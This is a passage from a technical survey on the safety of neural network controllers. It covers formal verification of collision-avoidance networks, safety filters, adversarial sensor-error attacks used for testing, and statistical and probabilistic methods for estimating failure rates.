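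Their main test concerns an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a control envelope that earlier researchers had already proved safe. The system has a separate network for each previous piece of advice to the pilot, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The tool analyzed eight of these networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight:

| Previous advice | Verdict | Hours in total | Hours to first counterexample | Regions with unsafe advice |
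|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 0.04 | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 0.08 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 0.97 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 0.36 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 1.39 | 5,259 |
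| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 0.53 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot had followed advice to climb when a network recommended a descent, and six seconds later the two aircraft came dangerously close. Most of the running time went into finding every unsafe region. A designer can use these regions to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback controller should take over.

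The two proofs hold for unlimited time, but they don't cover every encounter. Teuber and colleagues left out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and a partial search found counterexamples for the first two networks too when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. The proofs also assume exact inputs and arithmetic. In 2025 Teuber and other colleagues extended the approach to controllers that compute with finite precision.

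For a new plant, the main obstacle is finding and proving an envelope, which has to happen before the network analysis can begin. An envelope can also be stricter than safety requires, so a network that violates it isn't necessarily dangerous. Prebet and colleagues also found a mismatch between the written specification and the simulator supplied for training the networks. They had proved an envelope for highway driving in a single lane, where the other car can change speed and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power can vary. They tried to correct the mismatch but still found numerous unsafe decisions in the networks they trained.

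### Filtering the controller's output during operation

A designer who can't verify the network can add a *safety filter* that checks each control input before it reaches the plant. The filter passes an input that satisfies the barrier condition and replaces any other with the nearest input that does. The network can be any size because the proof relies only on the filter. But the filter uses the same sensors as the network, so it may pass an input that is safe for the measured state but unsafe for the true one.

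Consider a plant that moves at velocity f(x) + g(x)u, and let x̂ be the reading, which is within ε of the true state. Dean and colleagues introduced *measurement-robust control barrier functions* in 2020 for this situation. Their filter evaluates the barrier condition at x̂ and demands an additional margin:

∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u − (a + b|u|) ≥ −αh(x̂).

The margin has to cover the largest possible change in the condition between x̂ and x. The number a is therefore ε times the sum of the Lipschitz constants of ∇h·f and αh, and b is ε times the Lipschitz constant of ∇h·g. Any input that satisfies the stricter condition at x̂ satisfies the original one at the true state x.

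Sometimes no input satisfies the safety condition once the margin for sensor error is subtracted. Suppose a robot is driving towards a round obstacle, and x is its sideways distance from the line through the obstacle's centre. Steering at rate u increases the barrier function h at a rate of about cxu for some constant c, because turning left helps a robot that is left of the line and harms one that is right of it. If the sensor reading x̂ can be off by up to ε, the guaranteed increase is at most c|u|(|x̂| − ε). When the reading is within ε of the line, the robot might be on either side, so this increase is never positive and the best steering rate is zero. If the robot is getting too close and can only steer, no input satisfies the condition.

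The designer can look for such situations in advance. When readings are exact, Li and colleagues check whether a safe input exists at every state by testing only the extreme inputs, because the barrier condition is linear in u. With a single input and the extra margin, the verifier must also test u = 0, where the term b|u| has a kink. If it finds a reading with no acceptable input, the designer can improve the sensor, choose a different h or add a fallback such as braking. The fallback needs its own safety proof.

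## Searching for a successful attack

When a verifier returns "unknown" for a finished system that has to be judged as it is, without retraining the controller or adding a filter, the next step is to search for a counterexample. A counterexample is an allowed initial state and a sequence of allowed errors in the sensor readings that together lead to an unsafe state. Finding one shows that the system is unsafe, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it's safe unless the search covered every allowed combination.

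### Attacking one reading at a time

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Wang and colleagues used in the Cocktail study, needs only one gradient. The attacker chooses a quantity J to increase, computes how J changes with each reading, and shifts every reading by the full perturbation bound ε in the direction that raises J:

δ = ε · sign(∇J).

If J is linear over the permitted errors, the FGSM error is the worst one. Otherwise, the gradient at the true reading may not point toward the worst error. The capped-dose network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a gradient of zero at x = 0.75, so FGSM has no direction to move in, although a reading error of −0.5 would halve the dose. *Projected gradient* attacks take many small steps and clip the error back to the permitted range after each one. They would not move from the true reading here either, so attackers usually try several random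 starting errors.

A common choice for J is the distance between the actual control input and the one a correct reading would produce. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this attack as a baseline and notes that it doesn't explicitly aim at unsafe behaviour. The largest change in the control input is not always the most dangerous one. With the overreacting pump controller, x⁺ = −0.5x − 1.5δ, errors of 10 and −10 change the dose by the same amount, so an attacker maximising J may choose 10 at every step. If glucose starts on target, this never causes a violation, because glucose passes the limit of 25 within three steps only if the errors alternate in sign.

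*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar weakness in tests on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. The controllers had learned to earn a reward, for example for speed, while avoiding a cost for every time step outside a safe region or above a speed limit. The attack on the control input reduced the reward but did little to raise the cost. For a car driving in a circle, it did less harm than random errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot performing its task badly may also stay away from the dangerous region.

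They proposed two other attacks, which use critic networks to pick the reading error that maximizes either the estimated future cost or the estimated future reward. An optimal controller already gets as much reward as the safety limit allows, so the reward attack can raise the reward only by making the controller break the limit. For a car driving along a corridor, both attacks raised the average cost from 0.16 to 184 per run. In two of the six tasks, the reward attack caused roughly twice as many violations as the cost attack. The reward attack is also hard to notice, because the controller appears to work well to anyone who monitors only the reward.

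The critics in these attacks compute their estimates as if the controller will receive correct readings from the next step on, so they can miss an attack that needs several coordinated errors. If the pump's patient starts on target, no single error leads to a violation, and the critic's estimate is zero whichever error the attacker chooses.

### Planning a whole run

A search over a whole run treats all the errors δ(0), δ(1), … as unknowns and tries to make the smallest safety margin along the run negative. If the plant and controller are differentiable, one backward pass through the run gives the gradient for every error at once, even with four readings over 100 steps. For a patient who starts on target,

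x(3) = −0.375δ(0) + 0.75δ(1) − 1.5δ(2),

and the signs of the coefficients immediately give the alternating attack. With a neural controller, the search can stop at a harmless sequence that no small change makes worse. Restarting from other random sequences helps, but it can't show that no harmful sequence remains.

Gradients are less useful if the controller chooses among a few fixed commands, because a small change in a reading usually doesn't change the command. With k commands there are kᴴ possible command sequences over H steps, or about 30 billion for five commands over 15 steps, which is why *RampoNN* (2025) uses reachability analysis to guide its search.

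An attacker can also use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a rule that picks a sensor reading error for each system state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that finding the best rule is itself a standard reinforcement learning problem. The controller is fixed, so it becomes part of the plant, and the reading error replaces the control input. The adversary learns by trial and error, so it doesn't need the plant's equations. Reinforcement learning can handle more state variables than a Hamilton-Jacobi grid, but training may produce a mediocre adversary, and the result doesn't show how far it is from the best one.

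An attack can succeed without much inside knowledge. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, needed only 20 recordings of safe runs and a similar environment for practice. They trained a stand-in for the controller, a model of the plant, and a score that separates the states in the recordings from those that a learner visits. At each control step, the attack uses gradients to find an error that would steer the stand-in towards states unlike the recorded ones, then feeds the false reading to the real controller. Under this attack, a small camera-guided robot left its track in 17 of 19 runs. With random errors under the same bound, it stayed on the track in all five runs. The attack changed the compressed image data inside the software, so it assumes that the attacker has already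 broken into the perception system.

In simulation, the attack caused more violations than random errors in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation bound. In the other three, random errors caused at least as many, so simple attacks are worth running too. The tests of defences show how easily a weak attack can make a controller look safer than it is. Under the attack, one specially trained controller for the circling car had an average cost of 0.8 per run, compared with 96.8 for the ordinary controller. The specially trained controller's cost rose to 7.5 when Fan and colleagues let the attack use that controller's gradients.

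These figures are averages, but a single violation makes a strict safety property false. Even with correct readings, the ordinary controller for the circling car spent about one time step per run outside the safe region, so no attack was needed to refute its safety.

### The least noise that causes a failure

Exhaustive search is sometimes possible for controllers that choose among a few commands. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find the smallest noise that makes such a system fail from a given starting state. Noise affects the plant only by changing the command, so the search can branch over the commands instead of over infinitely many possible errors. Each branch leads to one exact state, which avoids the over-approximation of tracking sets of states.

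To find the least noise that produces a particular command, they use the network verifier nnenum. For a given noise bound, nnenum either proves that no permitted reading produces the command or returns a reading that does. A binary search then narrows the bound to within 0.01 percent of each variable's range, which takes about 14 calls if it starts from the full range. The rest of the method builds a tree:

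1. At the starting state, compute the least noise that produces each command. The command that the controller would choose anyway needs none.
2. Of all the branches not yet explored, follow the one that needs the least noise, and simulate one step of the plant under its command.
3. Compute the least noise for each command at the new state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the system enters an unsafe state.

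The noise of a run is the largest error it needs at any step. If a failing run needed less noise than the one the search found, every branch of that run would need less noise than the worst branch of the run found, so the search would have followed it to its end first. The result is therefore the true minimum for that starting state, up to the tolerance of the binary search and for runs up to the chosen length. Stopping the search early still gives a proved lower bound.

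For a whole set of starting states, Krish and colleagues repeat the search from selected starts, and the guarantee no longer covers the states in between. They tested four systems:

| System | Task | Commands | Least noise found, as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | avoid another aircraft | 5 | 0.6% |
| Dubins Rejoin | fly in formation without colliding | 16 | 7.2% |
| Cart Pole | balance a pole on a cart | 2 | 1.6% |
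| Lunar Lander | land on a pad | 4 | 0.1% |

According to the abstract, deviations under 1 percent make the systems fail, but the results support this only for ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander. The Lunar Lander figure also comes from an unfavourable start, above the pad but close to its edge. For Cart Pole, the search covered only 15 control steps, or 0.3 seconds at the simulator's standard rate, and a longer run might fail with less noise.

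For ACAS Xu, 0.6 percent means errors of about 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft and 2.3 degrees in each of two angles. The search ran backward from collisions because there are far fewer collision states than possible starting states. Krish and colleagues also tested errors in one variable at a time. An error of 1.4 percent in the direction of the other aircraft was enough to cause a collision, but an error in distance alone had to exceed 10 percent. Such results could help a designer decide which sensor to protect first. A single false reading did not cause a failure in any of the four systems, and most failing runs in the two aircraft systems needed errors at more than three quarters of the steps.

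The article gives no run times, but it says the method works only if the number of paths stays manageable. Over 15 steps, a choice of two commands allows up to 32,768 paths, while a choice of 16 allows more than 10¹⁸. For the same reason, the method cannot handle controllers with continuous outputs. Dubins Rejoin originally had one, which Krish and colleagues replaced with a version limited to four rudder and four throttle settings. When they fed the errors they had found to the original controller, the aircraft came close but never collided.

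On Cart Pole, they compared their method with three earlier attacks in 50 trials for which the least noise was 1.6 percent:

| Method | Least noise with any success | Noise needed to succeed in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-noise search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Adversary trained by reinforcement learning | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

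The Critical Point and Strategic attacks try to falsify as few readings as possible, so comparing attacks by noise level puts them at a disadvantage. Still, a tester who used only the Strategic Attack might have concluded that the cart tolerates 14 percent noise, almost nine times the level at which it can fail.

### Bracketing the tolerance

A larger perturbation bound permits every error that a smaller one does. A system that is safe under one bound is therefore safe under every smaller bound, and an attack that works under one bound works under every larger bound. The *tolerance* is the threshold between the safe and unsafe bounds. It is at least the largest bound that a verifier has proved safe and at most the smallest bound at which an attack has succeeded, provided that the proof and the attack refer to the same starting states, horizon and kind of errors.

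The small loop, whose numbers are all invented, shows how the two limits approach each other. The next state is 0.5x − 0.7δ, the state starts within 0.1 of zero, and anything beyond 0.2 is unsafe. The true radius approaches 1.4ε, so the tolerance is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.143. The verifier overestimates the radius because it adds an assumed relaxation error of 0.5(r + ε)², which it can reduce by splitting the range of readings at every step. The attacker starts at 0.1 and applies the largest permitted error in the same direction at every step.

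| Verifier | Largest ε proved safe | Attacker | Smallest successful ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| no splitting | 0.084 | falsifies one reading | 0.215 |
| two parts | 0.124 | falsifies two readings | 0.167 |
| four parts | 0.137 | falsifies five readings | 0.146 |

A wide gap means that the proof is loose, the attack is weak, or both. The tolerance could lie anywhere in the gap, so the midpoint is not a safe guess. In the first row, the midpoint is about 0.15, which is already unsafe. The proof was loose if further splitting raises the lower limit substantially, and the attack was weak if longer attacks or more restarts reduce the upper limit.

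The gap is almost closed for the Cart Pole trials, where the exhaustive search proves safety below 1.6 percent and the trained adversary succeeds at 1.65 percent. Wendl and colleagues bracket the worst total reward similarly, with a lower limit from CORA and an upper limit from attacks. They have only the attacks for their hopping robot, so its true worst case could be much worse than anything they observed.

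A wide gap matters only when the sensor's maximum error falls inside it. Even with the limits in the first row, a sensor in the small loop that is never off by more than 0.05 is good enough, and one that can be off by 0.25 is not. If the sensor can be off by 0.12, which is inside the gap, the verifier has to split the range of readings in two before it can prove the loop safe.

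## Estimating safety from random simulations

When no verifier can determine whether a system is safe at its sensor's maximum error, the most common fallback is to estimate how often the system fails. The tester draws starting states and sensor errors at random, simulates the control loop and counts the failures. The result is a failure probability with a margin of error. It applies to the real system only if the starting states and sensor errors in operation follow the same distribution as in the test.

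### How many runs a claim needs

The Cocktail study reported a safety rate of 98.8 percent from 500 runs, or 494 safe runs and six failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 97.4 to 99.6 percent. If the true rate were at the lower end, 494 or more safe runs would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper end 494 or fewer would be equally rare.

Suppose instead that every run is safe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.1 percent, the tester needs 0.999ᴺ to be at most 0.05, which takes 2,995 runs. For small p, the required number of runs is roughly 3/p.

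| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all safe | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed from 2,995 to about 4,700. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps running simulations until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

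The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables. Each run is either safe or unsafe, like a toss of a biased coin, so a quadrotor with twelve state variables needs no more runs than a pump with one, though each run takes longer. The test only estimates the probability of an unsafe run and doesn't show which states are dangerous.

Estimating a failure rate by counting failures becomes impractical when failures are rare. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) examined a neural controller for a car that has to climb a hill. Earlier researchers had proved that the controller performs well from every starting position in a certain range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the controller failed in 1.6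 of every 100,000 runs. They needed 50 million runs to measure this rate reliably. A tester who stopped after 3,000 runs would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures.

Estimating the failure rate in stages can reduce the number of runs needed. If one run in ten comes fairly close to failing, one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on, six stages reach a failure rate of one in a million, and each stage can be measured with a modest number of runs. Sinha and colleagues use a smoother version, which uses gradients to shift the sampling distribution gradually towards failures and then corrects for the shift. For a simulated rocket landing with a failure rate of 2.3 in 100,000, their method had a typical error of about 10 percent of the true rate, compared with about 105 percent for ordinary sampling with the same number of simulations. But its accuracy is guaranteed only in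 the limit of many samples, and the tester must still know the distribution of conditions in operation.

### Why random errors say little about an attacker

In the overreacting pump model, uniformly random errors push glucose from its target past the limit of 25 within three steps about once in 5,200 runs. A tester who simulates 3,000 runs has a 56 percent chance of seeing no violation, and would then correctly claim a failure rate below 0.1 percent. But an attacker who chooses errors of 10, −10 and 10 pushes glucose past the limit every time.

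The difference between random and deliberate errors grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose an attack works only if each of ten consecutive errors lies in the most harmful twentieth of its range. Random errors produce such a sequence about once in ten trillion runs, too rarely for random testing to be likely to find it, but an attacker can produce it deliberately by knowing which end of the range to use.

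If no outcome is more than K times as likely in operation as in the test, the failure rate in operation is at most K times the failure rate in the test. For ordinary changes in the weather or the patients, K may be 2 or 10, and a tester can compensate by running more simulations. For the attacker in the ten-step example, K is at least 20¹⁰, so the limit is too high to be useful.

The tester can also simulate an attack, but the estimate then covers only that attack. For example, no number of runs against an attacker who always adds 10 to the pump's reading would reveal the alternating attack. The Cocktail study's percentages under attack apply only to the fast gradient sign method.

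Apart from sampling error, a simulated safe control rate is an upper limit on the true rate. Each simulated run covers only one sequence of errors, so it can count an unsafe start as safe, but never the reverse. In the rover study, random simulations missed many unsafe states.

### Estimating how far a requirement must give way

Simulations can also show how much a designer would have to relax a requirement that the system doesn't meet. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, present a toolbox that records how far inside or outside the limit each run ends. It offers two rules for the number of runs, both with a confidence of 1 − β:

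- The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality requires N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2τ²). The measured share of runs within any given distance of the limit is then within τ of the true probability, for all distances at once.
- Scenario optimization requires N ≥ (1/Δ) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/β) + 1). If the designer widens the limit until it includes every run, a new run will stay within it with a probability of at least 1 − Δ.

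The main control example is an aircraft that taxis by camera, with random Gaussian noise on every pixel. The noise is unbounded, but this causes no difficulty because the claim is about probability rather than the worst case. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline with a heading of 10 degrees, and after 100 metres it should be within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90 percent probability. With β = 0.001 and τ = Δ = 0.1, the first method requires 381 runs, which took two hours, and the second requires 126. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the aircraft misses the requirement, and that the 1-metre limit would have to grow by 0.9 metres under the first method and 1.25 metres under the second.

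The two figures support different claims. The first method found the distance that contained 90 percent of the simulated runs, but with τ = 0.1 the true probability could be as low as 80 percent. The second figure guarantees 90 percent, but the rule behind it requires more runs than necessary. If the limit is set wide enough to contain all N runs, the chance that it will contain less than 90 percent of future runs is at most 0.9ᴺ, so 66 runs would have been enough.

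The need to widen the limit also doesn't prove that the aircraft fails the original requirement. If it met the 1-metre limit 95 percent of the time, a set of 126 runs would all succeed only about once in 640 attempts. The first method is more informative, since fewer than 90 percent of its runs ended within a metre. But the true probability could still be 90 percent unless the measured share was below 80 percent, which the paper doesn't report.

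### Reachable sets from samples

Sampling can cover worst cases if the tester also knows how quickly the outcome can change between samples. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, analyze a method called ε-RandUP, which has three steps:

1. Draw M random inputs, such as starting states, from the permitted set.
2. Simulate each one to get a final state.
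3. Take the convex hull of the final states and widen it by a margin m in every direction.

The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constant L of the whole simulation, from input to final state. If some sampled input lies within m/L of a given input, their final states differ by at most m, so the margin covers the difference. Now cover the boundary of the input set with D balls of radius m/(2L), and suppose that each random input has a probability of at least Λ of falling into any particular ball. The chance that some ball stays empty is at most D(1 − Λ)ᴹ. If none is empty, the widened hull contains every reachable state. (Sampling the boundary is enough only if the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the input set, which Lew and colleagues assume.)

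They applied this to the small double-integrator controller from Everett and colleagues' experiments. For m = 0.02 and L = 1, 1,400 samples from the boundary give a confidence of 99.99 percent. This confidence is consistent with a boundary of length 2, for which D is 100, Λ is 0.01, and 100 × 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.00008. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the random draw of samples. If the draw was good, the set covers every permitted input, including any an attacker chooses.

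Such coverage requires many more simulations as the number of inputs grows. Each sensor error is another input, as it would be for DeepNNC. Four readings per step over 100 steps give 400 errors, and dividing the range of each into ten intervals would produce 10⁴⁰⁰ cells for the errors alone. L also tends to grow with the horizon, and the tester may not know it for a complex network. Lew and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still run without a known L but then has no finite-sample guarantee.

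Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that no cleverer way of processing random samples avoids this growth in general. They consider noise-free systems with n state variables in which the distance between two runs grows by at most a factor of e^(LT) over the horizon T, where L now limits the rate of growth. To recover the true reachable set to within a distance r, with a probability of error of at most δ, any method needs at least

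(1/2) · (e^(LT)R / 2r)ⁿ · ln(1/2δ)

samples on some system in the class, where R measures the size of the initial set. If distances can grow by a factor of e, r is a tenth of R and δ is 0.05, this comes to about 210 samples for two variables, 7 million for six and 46 trillion for twelve.

This is consistent with 2,995 runs being enough for any number of variables, because those runs only put an upper bound on the probability of failure. A thin unsafe region can have a tiny probability and still lie far from every sampled state. Finding the shape of the whole set requires samples near all of it.

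Choosing samples adaptively helps somewhat, though the theorem doesn't cover it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a simulated robot arm, halving the error took about 12 times as many uniform samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Choosing samples to push the edge of the set outwards reduced those factors to about 7 and 23.

### Adding noise to the controller's readings

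*Randomized smoothing* produces a probability that does hold against attackers, by changing the controller. The designer adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the network receives it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for whole runs of such a controller. If a run succeeds with a probability of at least p without an attack, it succeeds under attack with a probability of at least

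Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. B limits the attack over the whole run. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared errors, and the attacker can divide it among the steps at will.

The guarantee works because the network receives only noisy readings. If the attacker's shifts are small compared with the noise, the shifted readings are statistically similar to unshifted ones, so no event can become much more or less likely. An attacker who watches the run and adapts complicates the proof, since each shift may depend on earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, adapting does no more harm than using all of B on the first reading. They also construct an environment in which the bound is exact, so improving it requires assumptions about the plant or the controller.

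The tester estimates p from simulations without any attack. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each certificate. If all 10,000 succeed, p is at least 0.9997 with 95 percent confidence, and the guaranteed success rate is about 99.2 percent for B = σ, 92 percent for B = 2σ and 67 percent for B = 3σ. The starting states must still follow the test distribution, but the smoothing noise is sure to follow its assumed distribution because the designer generates it.

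The experiments covered pole balancing, a car on a hill, and the video games Pong and Freeway. In pole balancing and a one-point version of Pong, smoothed controllers had a higher guaranteed average reward than unsmoothed ones actually got under attack. However, the certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, because an attacker who may shift every reading by up to ε has a total budget of B = ε√T, which grows with the number of steps T. For a pump that takes 288 readings a day with errors of up to 10 mg/dl, B is 170 mg/dl over a day. Keeping B/σ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation σ of 170 mg/dl, and no controller could dose insulin sensibly from such readings.

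*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies individual actions as well as the total reward, and *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives lower bounds on the average reward. A controller can meet such a bound and still fail in some runs, so these certificates are weaker than a proof of safety. They also apply only to the smoothed controller.

### Conformal prediction and changed conditions

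*Conformal prediction* uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one. Suppose a tester runs a camera-guided aircraft 99 times and records the largest position error in each run. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so there is at least a 95 percent chance that it falls at or below the 95th smallest recorded value. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

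The tester can use that value as the perturbation bound in an ordinary safety proof. If the proof succeeds, a new run is safe with at least 95 percent probability. The coverage of bounds on single images can shrink considerably over a run, and scoring whole runs avoids this problem. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly combines conformal bounds on perception errors with reachability analysis. When the plant's equations are unknown too, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) bounds the errors of a learned model and adds simulations from random starting states.

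The 95 percent is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 runs, about one calibration sample in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 91 percent of future runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen confidence for the tester's particular sample.

Recent work also deals with conditions that change after calibration. One correction weights each recorded error by how much more or less likely it has become, but the tester has to know these ratios. Changing the controller also causes difficulty because the system then visits different states. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the states into regions and assumes that the error distribution changes only gradually across states. A Lipschitz constant and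 the diameter of a region then limit the shift within it, and the method enlarges the error bound to account for that shift.

Smaller regions need less enlargement but more data. A conformal bound at the 95 percent level requires at least 19 recorded errors. Dividing each of four state variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions, so a separate bound for each region requires at least 190,000 recorded errors. These corrections also assume a limit on how far the distribution can shift, which an attacker who can choose any error within the perturbation bound may exceed.

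### Probability bounds for collision avoidance

A verifier can also bound the failure probability without drawing samples. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021; not the Katz who introduced Reluplex) did this in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They assumed that both aircraft accelerate at random with known probabilities. In their model, the other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all with equal probability, and a pilot who has received an instruction does the opposite 20 percent of the time.

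The method divides the possible states into cells and uses a network verifier to find every piece of advice that the network could give in each cell. It then works backward from near collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Those cells get a probability of 1. For every other cell c,

P(c) = max over a of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ of P(c′)).

Here a is any advice possible in the cell, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and c′ is any cell that the aircraft could then enter. Taking the worst advice and the worst next cell ensures that P is never an underestimate.

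The bound can be far too high if the cells are large. In a simplified version with the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, 340,000 cells gave a useless bound of 1 for encounters 40 seconds ahead. Splitting the cells whose next states differed most in risk reduced the bound to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and 0.0305 with 8.9 million. For the full system, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from every state 40 seconds ahead. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

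The six percent risk, which would be unacceptable in ordinary flight, is an upper bound for the worst starting state, in which both aircraft are already descending fast. With both aircraft in level flight, the bound was 4.73 percent. Unlike a count of safe runs, the bound requires no confidence level or assumption about how often each starting state occurs. But it depends on the assumed accelerations, and a hostile pilot who chose his own accelerations could cause a collision far more often.

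Katz and colleagues also assume exact sensor readings. Their calculation could allow for a bounded error by widening each cell before the network verifier lists the possible advice. The result would be an upper bound on the probability of a near collision when an attacker chooses the sensor errors and only the accelerations are random.
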